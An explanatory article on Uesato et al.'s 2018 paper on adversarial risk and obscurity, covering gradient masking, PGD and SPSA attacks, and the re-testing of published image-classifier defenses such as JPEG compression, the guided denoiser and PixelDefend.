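# "Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" (Uesato et al., 2018)

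## What the paper argues and how it defines robustness

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* is a 2018 paper by Jonathan Uesato, Brendan O'Donoghue, Aaron van den Oord and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm. It examines proposed defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Many of those defenses had impressive test results, but Uesato and colleagues argue that much of this success reflected weak attacks. A defense can pass a test by making adversarial examples hard to find without removing any of them. When the researchers ran stronger attacks, the accuracy of several published defenses fell to near zero.

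Uesato and colleagues looked beyond image recognition to settings where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. An average over test cases is a poor guide in these settings, since a model can do very well on average and still fail badly on some rare input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculated in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A tester who searches for failures can do much better. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) extended the point to failures that arise naturally, without an attacker, in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind article that Uesato co-wrote. In the 2018 paper's acknowledgements, Uesato and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Arka Pal for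 early discussion of the ideas.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and scores each class it can recognize; its answer is the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool another network trained on different data. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a sloth, then labels an almost identical picture a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. No pixel differs by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

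That cap on the change to any one pixel is the perturbation budget, ε. With ε = 8, each pixel value may go up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255. Without a cap, an attacker could replace the sloth with a race car, and the model would be right to change its answer. Even a small budget can change the output a lot. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model that has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε*mn*. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

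An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and its defense, and can therefore compute the gradient. The gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how the model's error would change if that pixel changed slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, follows the gradient step by step and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves. An attacker without access to the model can try a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on another model and trying them on the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They could observe only the labels it returned, so they used those labels to train a substitute model and attacked the substitute. MetaMind's classifier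 misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images.

Robustness claims are usually about white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Uesato and colleagues took their central term, "obscurity", from "security through obscurity", the name for relying on the enemy's ignorance.

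### Gradient masking

A white-box attack can fail even though the model is still vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, give the example of a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image changes these percentages slightly, so an attacker can use the gradient to find which changes favor "cat". If the classifier reports only its top answer, "airplane", tiny changes no longer alter the output, and the gradient is zero. But the classifier still labels the same images "cat", so it is just as vulnerable. An attacker can often find such images by attacking a smooth substitute model, then use them against the original classifier.

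Masking can also be hard to notice. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a staircase function that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the network receives it. The network works almost exactly as before, but its output now changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Masking can be unintentional. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method meant to smooth a network's responses. A simple one-step gradient attack failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but succeeded when they computed it on an undistilled substitute and transferred it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), whose paper appeared while Uesato and colleagues were finishing theirs, studied a special case of masking called "obfuscated gradients" and reached similar conclusions.

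A gradient attack may fail because the model has few adversarial examples, or because it has many that the attack could not find. The definitions in the 2018 paper formalize this ambiguity.

### From expected risk to adversarial risk

Let $m_\theta$ be a model with parameters θ, and let $\ell(m_\theta(x), y)$ be its loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Inputs and labels come from a data distribution $D$. Ordinary machine learning tries to make the expected risk small:

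$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(m_\theta(x), y)$$

This is the average loss on inputs drawn from $D$, and it can hide an arbitrarily bad result on any single input. Where losses have no ceiling there is a further trouble: a test-set estimate of the average can vary enormously with whether a rare disaster happens to be in the sample. For high-stakes uses, one would therefore also like the worst-case risk to be small:

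$$\sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(m_\theta(x), y)$$

Here supp($D$), the support of the distribution, is roughly the set of inputs and labels that $D$ could produce, and sup is the highest loss anywhere in that set (strictly, the least upper bound). Nobody can compute this loss for a realistic model, because an exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of pixels and would require knowing the correct label of every possible image, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

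Uesato and colleagues fall back on a local version, the adversarial risk:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; w_\theta(x, y), \qquad \text{where} \quad w_\theta(x, y) = \sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)$$

Here $w_\theta(x, y)$ is the worst loss within the neighborhood $N_\epsilon(x)$, the set of permitted inputs within distance ε of $x$, and $L(\theta)$ is the average of these worst losses over all inputs. This definition confines the search to a small region around a picture whose label is known. If ε is small enough for that label to hold throughout the region, ordinary optimization methods can search for the worst point.

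The formula predates the paper. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the training of a robust model as a min-max problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and their $L$ is the ordinary loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues traced formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Uesato and colleagues added an account of how far published numbers can be from the adversarial risk.

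Adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk. Uesato and colleagues define $N_\epsilon(x)$ to contain only points in the support of $D$. If the label stays the same across the neighborhood, every pair $(x', y)$ in the local search also belongs to the global one. No local maximum can then exceed the global maximum, so the average of the local maxima can't either. A high adversarial risk therefore implies a high worst-case risk, but a low one implies little about inputs far from the test images.

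The experiments do not quite match this definition. Their attacks search every valid image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε, without checking that $D$ could have produced it. Adversarial perturbations look like faint, carefully arranged noise, and Goodfellow and colleagues had described such inputs as unlikely to occur naturally. If some of them lie outside the support of $D$, finding them does not bound the worst-case risk as the paper defines it, and a strict reader could refuse to count them. This objection has limited force because unlikely inputs can still be in the support. If camera noise can produce any small pixel pattern with some tiny probability, the two neighborhoods coincide. In a security setting, the attacker also supplies the input, so it does not matter whether $D$ would have produced it. Mądry and colleagues put no such condition on their set $S$, and the rest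 of this account follows them and the experiments in using adversarial risk to mean the worst loss anywhere within the budget.

### Surrogate risk and obscurity

Even the local maximum is out of reach in general, so evaluators run an attack. Write $f(\theta, x, y)$ for the altered image that an attack $f$ produces from $x$. The surrogate adversarial risk is the average loss on these images:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta, x, y)), y)$$

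This is the number that papers report, usually as an accuracy. With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversarial accuracy is $1-\hat{L}$.

An ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of expected risk, and its error tends to shrink as the test set grows. The surrogate risk can underestimate the adversarial risk but never overestimate it. The attack returns a single point in the neighborhood, and the loss there cannot exceed the maximum, so $\hat{L}(\theta, f) \le L(\theta)$ for every attack. Adding test images does not make the attack stronger. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, but the attack may be missing half of all the failures, and using a million images would not reduce that share.

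Uesato and colleagues call the gap the model's obscurity to the attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

The surrogate risk equals the true risk minus the obscurity. A researcher who keeps whichever defense lowers the surrogate risk may therefore be lowering the true risk or raising the obscurity, and can't tell which from the reported number.

Suppose 95 of 100 test images have an adversarial example within the budget. The 95 include any image the model already gets wrong, since making no change is within the budget. Attack A finds adversarial examples for 40 images. Attack B finds them for 80, including all of A's 40.

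| | Surrogate risk | Reported accuracy | Obscurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.40 | 60% | 0.55 |
| Attack B | 0.80 | 20% | 0.15 |
| Perfect attack | 0.95 | 5% | 0 |

The evaluator cannot see the last row or the last column. With only attack A, they would report 60% accuracy and could not prove any obscurity. Running B as well shows that the true risk is at least 0.80, so A's obscurity is at least 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The evaluator cannot prove more than that, although the real figure is 0.55. Of the 20 images that survived both attacks, 15 are vulnerable and 5 are safe, but the evaluator cannot tell from the results which are which.

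### Attacks bound the risk from below, proofs from above

Any attack, however crude, gives a valid lower bound on adversarial risk, because each adversarial example it finds is real. An upper bound requires a proof, or certificate, that no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the true worst-case loss lies between the value an attack reaches and the value a certificate guarantees. Computing that loss exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

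One common way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel may take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no permitted change can alter the answer. The bounds are wider than necessary, so an image that can't be certified may still be safe. If the evaluator in the toy case could certify 3 of the 5 safe images, the risk would have to lie between 0.80 and 0.97, and A's obscurity between 0.40 and 0.57.

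Only a proof can guarantee robustness. CLEVER, a score proposed by other researchers in 2018, samples a model's gradients to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool it. Goodfellow showed that CLEVER fails on a staircase function, where the sampled gradients are zero and a fragile model gets an excellent score. As he put it, "An estimate of a bound is not a bound." Carlini and colleagues point out that even a sound certificate typically covers a specific set of examples and proves nothing about other inputs.

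Certified training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and attacks remain the usual way to measure robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust model listed for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at ε = 8. In the 2018 paper's terms, its surrogate risk is 0.2472. Its true adversarial risk on those images is at least that high, but the leaderboard figure alone does not show how much higher it might be.

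### Why the authors want transparent models

Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack has low obscurity on it. A transparent model can still have no robustness. If a gradient attack reduces an undefended network to 0% accuracy, the surrogate risk is 1, the highest possible value under the 0–1 loss, so the obscurity must be zero and the network is perfectly transparent. Transparency is much harder to establish in a model that keeps some accuracy under attack, because that accuracy might come from robustness or from obscurity.

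Uesato et al. still want transparent models, for three reasons. First, without them, nobody can measure the true adversarial risk, so a high score could mean either that the defense was strong or that the attack was weak. Second, transparency lets a developer learn before deployment that a model can fail catastrophically. Third, in adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. This works only if the examples take little computation to find, so a defense that hides them from the evaluator also hides them from the developer.

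Neither the adversarial risk nor the obscurity of a new defense can be computed directly, but Uesato and colleagues think obscurity is much easier to reason about in advance. Determining whether a model has any adversarial examples would require computing the intractable maximum. They instead ask whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if the model had them, and an evaluator can often make a fair guess from how the defense and attack work.

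## How to choose an attack and run SPSA

Uesato and colleagues offer two heuristics for predicting whether an evaluation would miss adversarial examples, based on the design of the defense and the attack. Confirming the prediction requires running a stronger attack.

### Would the attack find what it is looking for?

An attack searches for the image that scores best on some objective. The first heuristic for choosing an attack is to check whether optimizing its objective with unlimited computation would find the worst image for the model under test.

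Many transfer attacks fail because they are optimized against a different model from the one being evaluated. Suppose a defense applies a transformation $t$, such as a blur, before passing the image to a classifier $m$, so the complete model is $m \circ t$. If an evaluator computes adversarial examples on $m$ alone, more steps produce an image that fools $m$ more thoroughly, but the blur may erase the changes that fooled $m$, and the search doesn't correct for that. Uesato and colleagues note that a model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its ordinary accuracy against a transfer attack, depending on how closely it resembles the model used to create the attack. Even models that share most of their weights may not be similar enough for the attack to transfer. Transfer is more reliable when the attacker trains the substitute model to imitate the target, as in the MetaMind attack.

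The second heuristic is to ask whether the true objective is well-behaved enough for a search to make progress on it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that gradient search finds adversarial examples for largely the same reasons that it trains neural networks. Attacks therefore stall on the same problems that stall training, such as gradients that vanish over a long computation or operations that jump between discrete values. These problems can keep an attack on the complete model at its starting point even when its objective is correct.

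These answers determine the attack. If the complete model is differentiable and has useful gradients, the evaluator runs PGD through all of it, including preprocessing. If the model makes random choices, the evaluator averages the gradient over them. If the gradients are missing or vanish, the evaluator estimates them from the model's outputs, as SPSA does. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) lists the usual names for these obstacles. "Stochastic" gradients come from randomness, "shattered" gradients come from non-differentiable operations, and "vanishing" gradients converge to zero.

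Carlini and colleagues also recommend starting with PGD when the budget caps the change to each pixel. They add that PGD's designers developed it on standard networks, so it may be less effective against a new architecture or training method. They also note that no attack is strongest on every model. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. The Basic Iterative Method, for example, is almost the same as PGD without the random starting point.

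### The margin loss and the PGD update

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Write $m_\theta(x)_j$ for the logit of class $j$. For an image $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$, Uesato and colleagues minimize the margin between the correct class and its closest rival:

$$J(x) = m_\theta(x)_{y_0} - \max_{j \neq y_0} m_\theta(x)_j \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

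The attack must keep the perturbation within a set budget. If the correct class "cat" has a logit of 7 and the runner-up "dog" has 4, the margin is 3. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is harder to optimize than the margin loss because it depends on the probability of the correct class. With two classes and a margin of 20, that probability is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. If an attacker reduces the margin to 19, the margin loss changes by 1, but the probability still rounds to 1, so a cross-entropy loss computed from it stays the same.

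PGD lowers the margin by repeating one update:

$$x^{+} = \Pi_{N_\epsilon(x_0)}\big(x - \alpha \nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. The published equation has a plus sign, but it should be a minus because the attacker is minimizing $J$. A plus would raise the margin and make the model more confident in the right answer. When each pixel can change by at most ε, the projection clips any pixel that goes past that limit. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, ε is 8 and a step takes it to 111, the projection returns it to 108.

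Uesato and colleagues made two changes to this basic version. They started from a random point within the budget, in case masked gradients made the area around the original image a poor place to start. They also replaced the plain gradient step with Adam, a standard optimizer that divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by that gradient's typical size. Each pixel then moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's scale.

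### Averaging over randomness

Some defenses randomly resize or shift each image before classifying it. A perturbation optimized against one shift may fail on the next. Attackers can address this by minimizing the expected margin, $\mathbb{E}[J(x)]$, where the expectation is over the model's random choices. This method is called expectation over transformation.

At each step, the attacker can draw one random setting and use its gradient to update the input, instead of computing the expectation exactly. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so these updates are correct on average, and drawing several settings per step makes them less noisy. For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to a single value and confirming that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

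### SPSA line by line

James Spall introduced simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992), as a general method for optimizing systems whose outputs an engineer can measure but whose gradients are unavailable. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack. It takes the margin $J$, a starting image with $D$ pixel values, a probe size δ, a step size α and a batch size $n$. Each iteration $t$ goes as follows:

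1. Draw $n$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each has $D$ entries, and each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each direction, measure the margin at $x_t + \delta v_i$ and at $x_t - \delta v_i$. Every pixel moves at once, some up and some down.
3. Turn each pair of measurements into a gradient estimate, $g_i = \dfrac{J(x_t + \delta v_i) - J(x_t - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i^{-1}$, where $v_i^{-1}$ contains the reciprocal of each entry.
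4. Average the estimates and step downhill: $x'_t = x_t - \alpha \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$.
5. Project: take as $x_{t+1}$ the allowed image closest to $x'_t$. (The published line has the distance from $x'_t$ to $x_0$, which is the same whichever image one picks, so it must be a misprint.)

SPSA estimates a gradient from two measurements, though the estimate is noisy. Changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the effect takes $2D$ measurements per gradient, or 301,056 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, compared the two methods on a simulated wastewater plant whose controller had 412 adjustable weights. Their accuracy was very similar after the first few iterations, but over the whole run SPSA used 160 measurements and the one-at-a-time method used 65,920.

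### Why the estimate is right on average

For a small δ and a smooth $J$, the difference between the two measurements is close to $2\delta\,(v \cdot \nabla J)$, the slope in direction $v$ times the distance between the two points. The entries of $v$ are ±1, so each is its own reciprocal, and the estimate for pixel $k$ becomes

$$g_k \approx v_k \sum_l v_l\, \partial_l J = \partial_k J + \sum_{l \neq k} v_k v_l\, \partial_l J$$

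The first term is the correct answer, because $v_k^2 = 1$. The other terms come from the other pixels. For two different pixels, $v_k v_l$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so these terms average to zero. A small bias remains, which Spall shows is proportional to δ².

If a function of two variables has gradient (3, −1), its slope in direction (1, 1) is 3 − 1 = 2, so SPSA estimates the gradient as (2, 2). In direction (1, −1) the slope is 3 + 1 = 4, so the estimate is (4, −4). Both estimates are wrong, and the first has the wrong sign for the second variable, but their mean is the true gradient, (3, −1). The other two directions, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same two estimates.

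The interference also sets the variance. For one direction, the variance of $g_k$ is the sum of the squared slopes of all the other pixels. In the example, the first component is 2 or 4, with variance 1 = (−1)², and the second is 2 or −4, with variance 9 = 3². Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar g_k) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l \neq k} (\partial_l J)^2$$

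The gradient estimate is still noisy because an image has so many pixels. If all 150,528 pixel values have equal slope, the standard error for any one pixel with 8,192 directions is about 4.3 times the slope itself. The estimate is useful because the attack needs only a direction that lowers the margin overall. With $n$ directions and $D$ pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{n/(n + D - 1)}$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The cosine is 0.23 for 8,192 directions and 0.04 for 256. Errors also partly cancel across iterations.

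SPSA uses ±1 entries because it divides by each entry, and entries close to zero would produce enormous estimates. Spall's conditions therefore rule out the normal and uniform distributions, which can both give values arbitrarily close to zero.

### Why finite steps help

SPSA can overcome some kinds of gradient masking because it measures how a function changes over a finite distance, while an exact gradient describes only an infinitesimally small region. For example, the staircase function $f(x) = \lfloor 10x \rfloor / 10$ rounds down to the nearest tenth, so its gradient at $x = 0.55$ is zero. With a probe size of 0.1, the two measurements are $f(0.65) = 0.6$ and $f(0.45) = 0.4$, and the estimated slope is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is the overall slope of the staircase. With a probe size of 0.01, both measurements are 0.5, so the estimate is 0, the same as the gradient.

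The probe must therefore be wide enough to cross the steps, but a wider probe also increases the bias. Bhagoji, He and colleagues tested different probe sizes in a related finite-difference attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a loss based on logits, probes from 0.01 down to 0.0001 worked about equally well; below that, the differences became too small to measure reliably. Cross-entropy was more sensitive to probe size and worked best at 1.0, which is another argument for the margin loss.

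Even a good probe size does not help if the model returns only a label, because the two probes produce identical outputs unless one happens to cross into another class. A white-box evaluator can read the model's logits instead. For other cases, Carlini and colleagues recommend adding an attack that needs only labels.

An SPSA run that finds no adversarial example does not prove that the model is safe, because the convergence guarantees for SPSA do not strictly apply to the attack. Uesato and colleagues cite a proof that the method's randomness lets it reach the global minimum under certain conditions, but they acknowledge that their attack does not meet those conditions exactly. Spall's convergence results require a function that is smooth near the solution, and step and probe sizes that shrink toward zero at suitable rates. The attack keeps its probe size fixed, and evaluators often use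 it because the model is not smooth.

### Settings and cost

For their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a probe size of 0.01, an Adam learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 8,192 and at most 100 iterations. They stopped an attack early if a wrong class led by more than five logits (a margin below −5). Many attacks finished in fewer than ten iterations.

These numbers make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adam moves a pixel by about 0.01 per iteration, so on the 0–255 scale 100 iterations would move it by about 1, too little to use up even a budget of ε = 2. On the 0–1 scale, 0.01 is about 2.5 out of 255. The probes are also this size, so at ε = 2 they go slightly beyond the budget. This is allowed because only the final image has to stay within it.

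SPSA needs a lot of computation. Running 100 iterations at a batch size of 8,192 takes about 0.8 million model evaluations per image if the batch size is the number of individual points, and 1.6 million if it is the number of pairs. It is the number of pairs in the published algorithm and in Torchattacks, a later attack library, but the number of points in the documentation for CleverHans' attacks module, which includes the researchers' own implementation. A PGD run of the same length needs only 100 gradient computations, so SPSA makes sense mainly where PGD has failed or might be misleading.

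CleverHans is an open-source library of attacks and defenses. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) explain that without shared code, nobody can tell whether a good benchmark result reflects a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. But shared code can have faults. A user found that the CleverHans gradient estimates were 100 times too small and filed a bug report on GitHub, *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*. The error was harmless because Adam's step size doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, but with plain gradient descent every step would have been 100 times too short.

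The default settings matter more. CleverHans uses 128 samples per update by default, while the paper uses 64 times as many. Torchattacks also defaults to 128 samples, and to a single iteration, in which Adam can move each pixel by only about 0.01. The stopping threshold can matter too. According to CleverHans, a threshold of 0 guarantees that the attack returns any adversarial example it reaches. With a threshold of −5, the search continues past a margin of, say, −3 and could drift back to a correctly classified image.

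### Comparison with other gradient-free attacks

Uesato and colleagues also tried two other gradient-free methods. Natural evolution strategies (NES) works much like SPSA but draws its directions from a normal distribution and multiplies by their entries instead of dividing by them, so entries near zero cause no problems. Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) estimates the slope for individual pixel values and updates them separately.

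They ran all three at ε = 2 against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with no defense, on 100 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network classifies 75% of unaltered images correctly. Each attack had up to 300 iterations, and these are the accuracies that remained:

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
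| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The numbers are accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The published caption is headed "Attack success rate with increasing computation", but its next sentence makes clear that accuracy is what was measured.

SPSA and NES are indistinguishable here, as the mathematics suggests. Writing $\|\nabla J\|^2$ for the sum of the squared slopes, the variance of the slope estimate for one pixel value is $\|\nabla J\|^2 - (\partial_k J)^2$ with SPSA's ±1 directions and $\|\nabla J\|^2 + (\partial_k J)^2$ with NES's normally distributed ones. One squared slope makes little difference to a sum over 150,000 pixel values. ZOO did much worse, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the researchers left out the sampling and dimension-reduction techniques it normally uses on ImageNet. At a batch size of 256, it could make at most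 76,800 single-value updates in 300 iterations, enough to reach only about half the values in a 224-by-224 image. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, all three methods reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5% to 0% with fewer than 32,768 model evaluations per image, and SPSA brought it below 5% after 2,048.

Uesato and colleagues concluded that the choice of gradient-free optimizer is relatively unimportant, since any attack gives a valid lower bound on the adversarial risk. SPSA and NES performed almost equally well, which supports this conclusion. But a valid bound can still be loose, and the batch size made a large difference. An evaluator who ran SPSA with a batch size of 256 would have measured 29% adversarial accuracy for this undefended network, when the true figure on those images was 0%.

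## What happened when published defenses were tested again in 2018

Uesato and colleagues re-tested defenses from five papers published in 2017. They suspected that the attacks in four of the papers would miss adversarial examples. They did not suspect this of the fifth paper, on adversarial training, which they included as a comparison. For each defense, they first ran the same kind of attack as the original paper and then one they expected to be stronger. They used 1,000 random test images each time, except for PixelDefend, where they could manage only 100.

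| Defense | Data and budget | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | New attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | PGD through the whole model | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | Averaged gradients | about 1% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
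| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA itself broke only two of these defenses, JPEG compression and PixelDefend. Ordinary gradient attacks broke the guided denoiser, the random resizing, and a detector of adversarial examples (not shown in the table) once those attacks covered the whole model.

### Tests that attacked only the classifier

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways to transform an image before classifying it. One was JPEG compression, which removes fine detail and, with it, part of an adversarial perturbation. Another, total variance minimization, keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them. A third, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches in a database of a million patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues argued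 that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, because an attacker can follow gradients through a differentiable one, such as a median filter.

They criticized some earlier defenses for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, but the attacker in their own tests did not know about the transformation. They computed adversarial images on a classifier alone and then transformed them, which makes this a transfer attack. Uesato and colleagues thought such a test would miss adversarial examples because the rounding step in JPEG provides no useful gradient and the transfer attack optimizes against the wrong model. When Uesato and colleagues ran a transfer attack, accuracy was 15% with JPEG compression and 0% without it. When they ran SPSA on the compression and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

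Guo and colleagues had already called JPEG compression a weak defense when the attacker has the network retrained on compressed images. Uesato and colleagues chose it as a clear illustration and suggested that similar arguments applied to the other transformations, but they did not report attacks on those.

The high-level guided denoiser, a more impressive defense, won a 2017 competition in which 107 teams' defenses faced 156 attacks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) began with a network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it. When they trained this network to restore the original pixels, a little noise remained, and the classifier's successive layers amplified it until the classifier gave the wrong answer. They therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier's logits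 on the cleaned image match its logits on the original. At ε = 4, accuracy rose from 20.0% with the pixel-based denoiser to 75.2% with the guided one, nearly matching its 76.2% on unaltered images.

Liao and colleagues called this a white-box test, but they had computed the attacks on undefended classifiers. They conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, meaning that the attacker does not know about the defense. Uesato and colleagues noticed that the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so it and the classifier can be treated as one network. They ran standard PGD through the combined network, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

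Athalye and Carlini (2018) confirmed this separately in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, where they attacked the denoiser using the code and trained model that its designers had released. Unmodified PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 4 and could make the model give any wrong answer they chose. They argued that security against oblivious attackers, who are unaware of the defense, has little value because a serious attacker would consider that one might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had earlier defined this type of attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against a very weak one. The competition result still has some meaning, and Uesato and colleagues counted the denoiser as progress against attackers who have no access to the model.

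### Random resizing and the 21 patterns

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a defense that needs no retraining. It resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position inside a black 331-by-331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A perturbation that works for one combination often fails for another, and the attacker cannot know which one the model will use.

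Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the randomization. They called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible", so for their strongest test they chose 21 fixed patterns and looked for a perturbation that fooled the classifier on all of them. On a standard network called Inception-v3, one such attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 chosen patterns but only to 62.9% on freshly drawn ones, a warning sign that the attack had fitted its perturbations to the 21 patterns.

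Uesato and colleagues instead averaged over the randomness by drawing a new pattern at every step. Accuracy fell from 36% under the 21-pattern attack to about 1%. They ran at most 100 steps per image, so each attack used fewer than 1% of the possible patterns. An attacker can find a perturbation that works on most patterns without trying them all.

### PixelCNN as a detector and as a filter

PixelCNN is a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and so assigns a probability to a whole image. Van den Oord, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had helped develop it. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found that PixelCNN gave adversarial examples much lower probabilities than ordinary images, and they built two defenses on this finding.

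One defense flags improbable images as suspicious. Uesato and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of natural CIFAR-10 images, and it caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced at ε = 8. But PGD had been trying only to fool the classifier, so it had no reason to avoid improbable images. They then added a second term to its objective:

$$J(x) + \lambda\, l_{\mathrm{CNN}}(x)$$

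Here $J$ is the margin, $l_{\mathrm{CNN}}$ is the negative log-likelihood, which is high for images to which PixelCNN assigns low probability, and λ sets the weight of that term. With the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the new adversarial examples. PixelCNN assigned them higher probability than the natural images they came from. This is strong evidence that adversarial examples don't have to be improbable, at least by PixelCNN's measure.

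The other defense, PixelDefend, is designed to repair the image before classification. It goes through the pixel values in order and changes each to the most probable value within 16 steps of its input value. Song and colleagues mostly tested it with attacks computed on the undefended classifier. They also tried to attack the complete model by following gradients back through every step of the repair, but the gradients vanished over this long computation and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Song and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the complete model are hard to find, and invited others to look for some.

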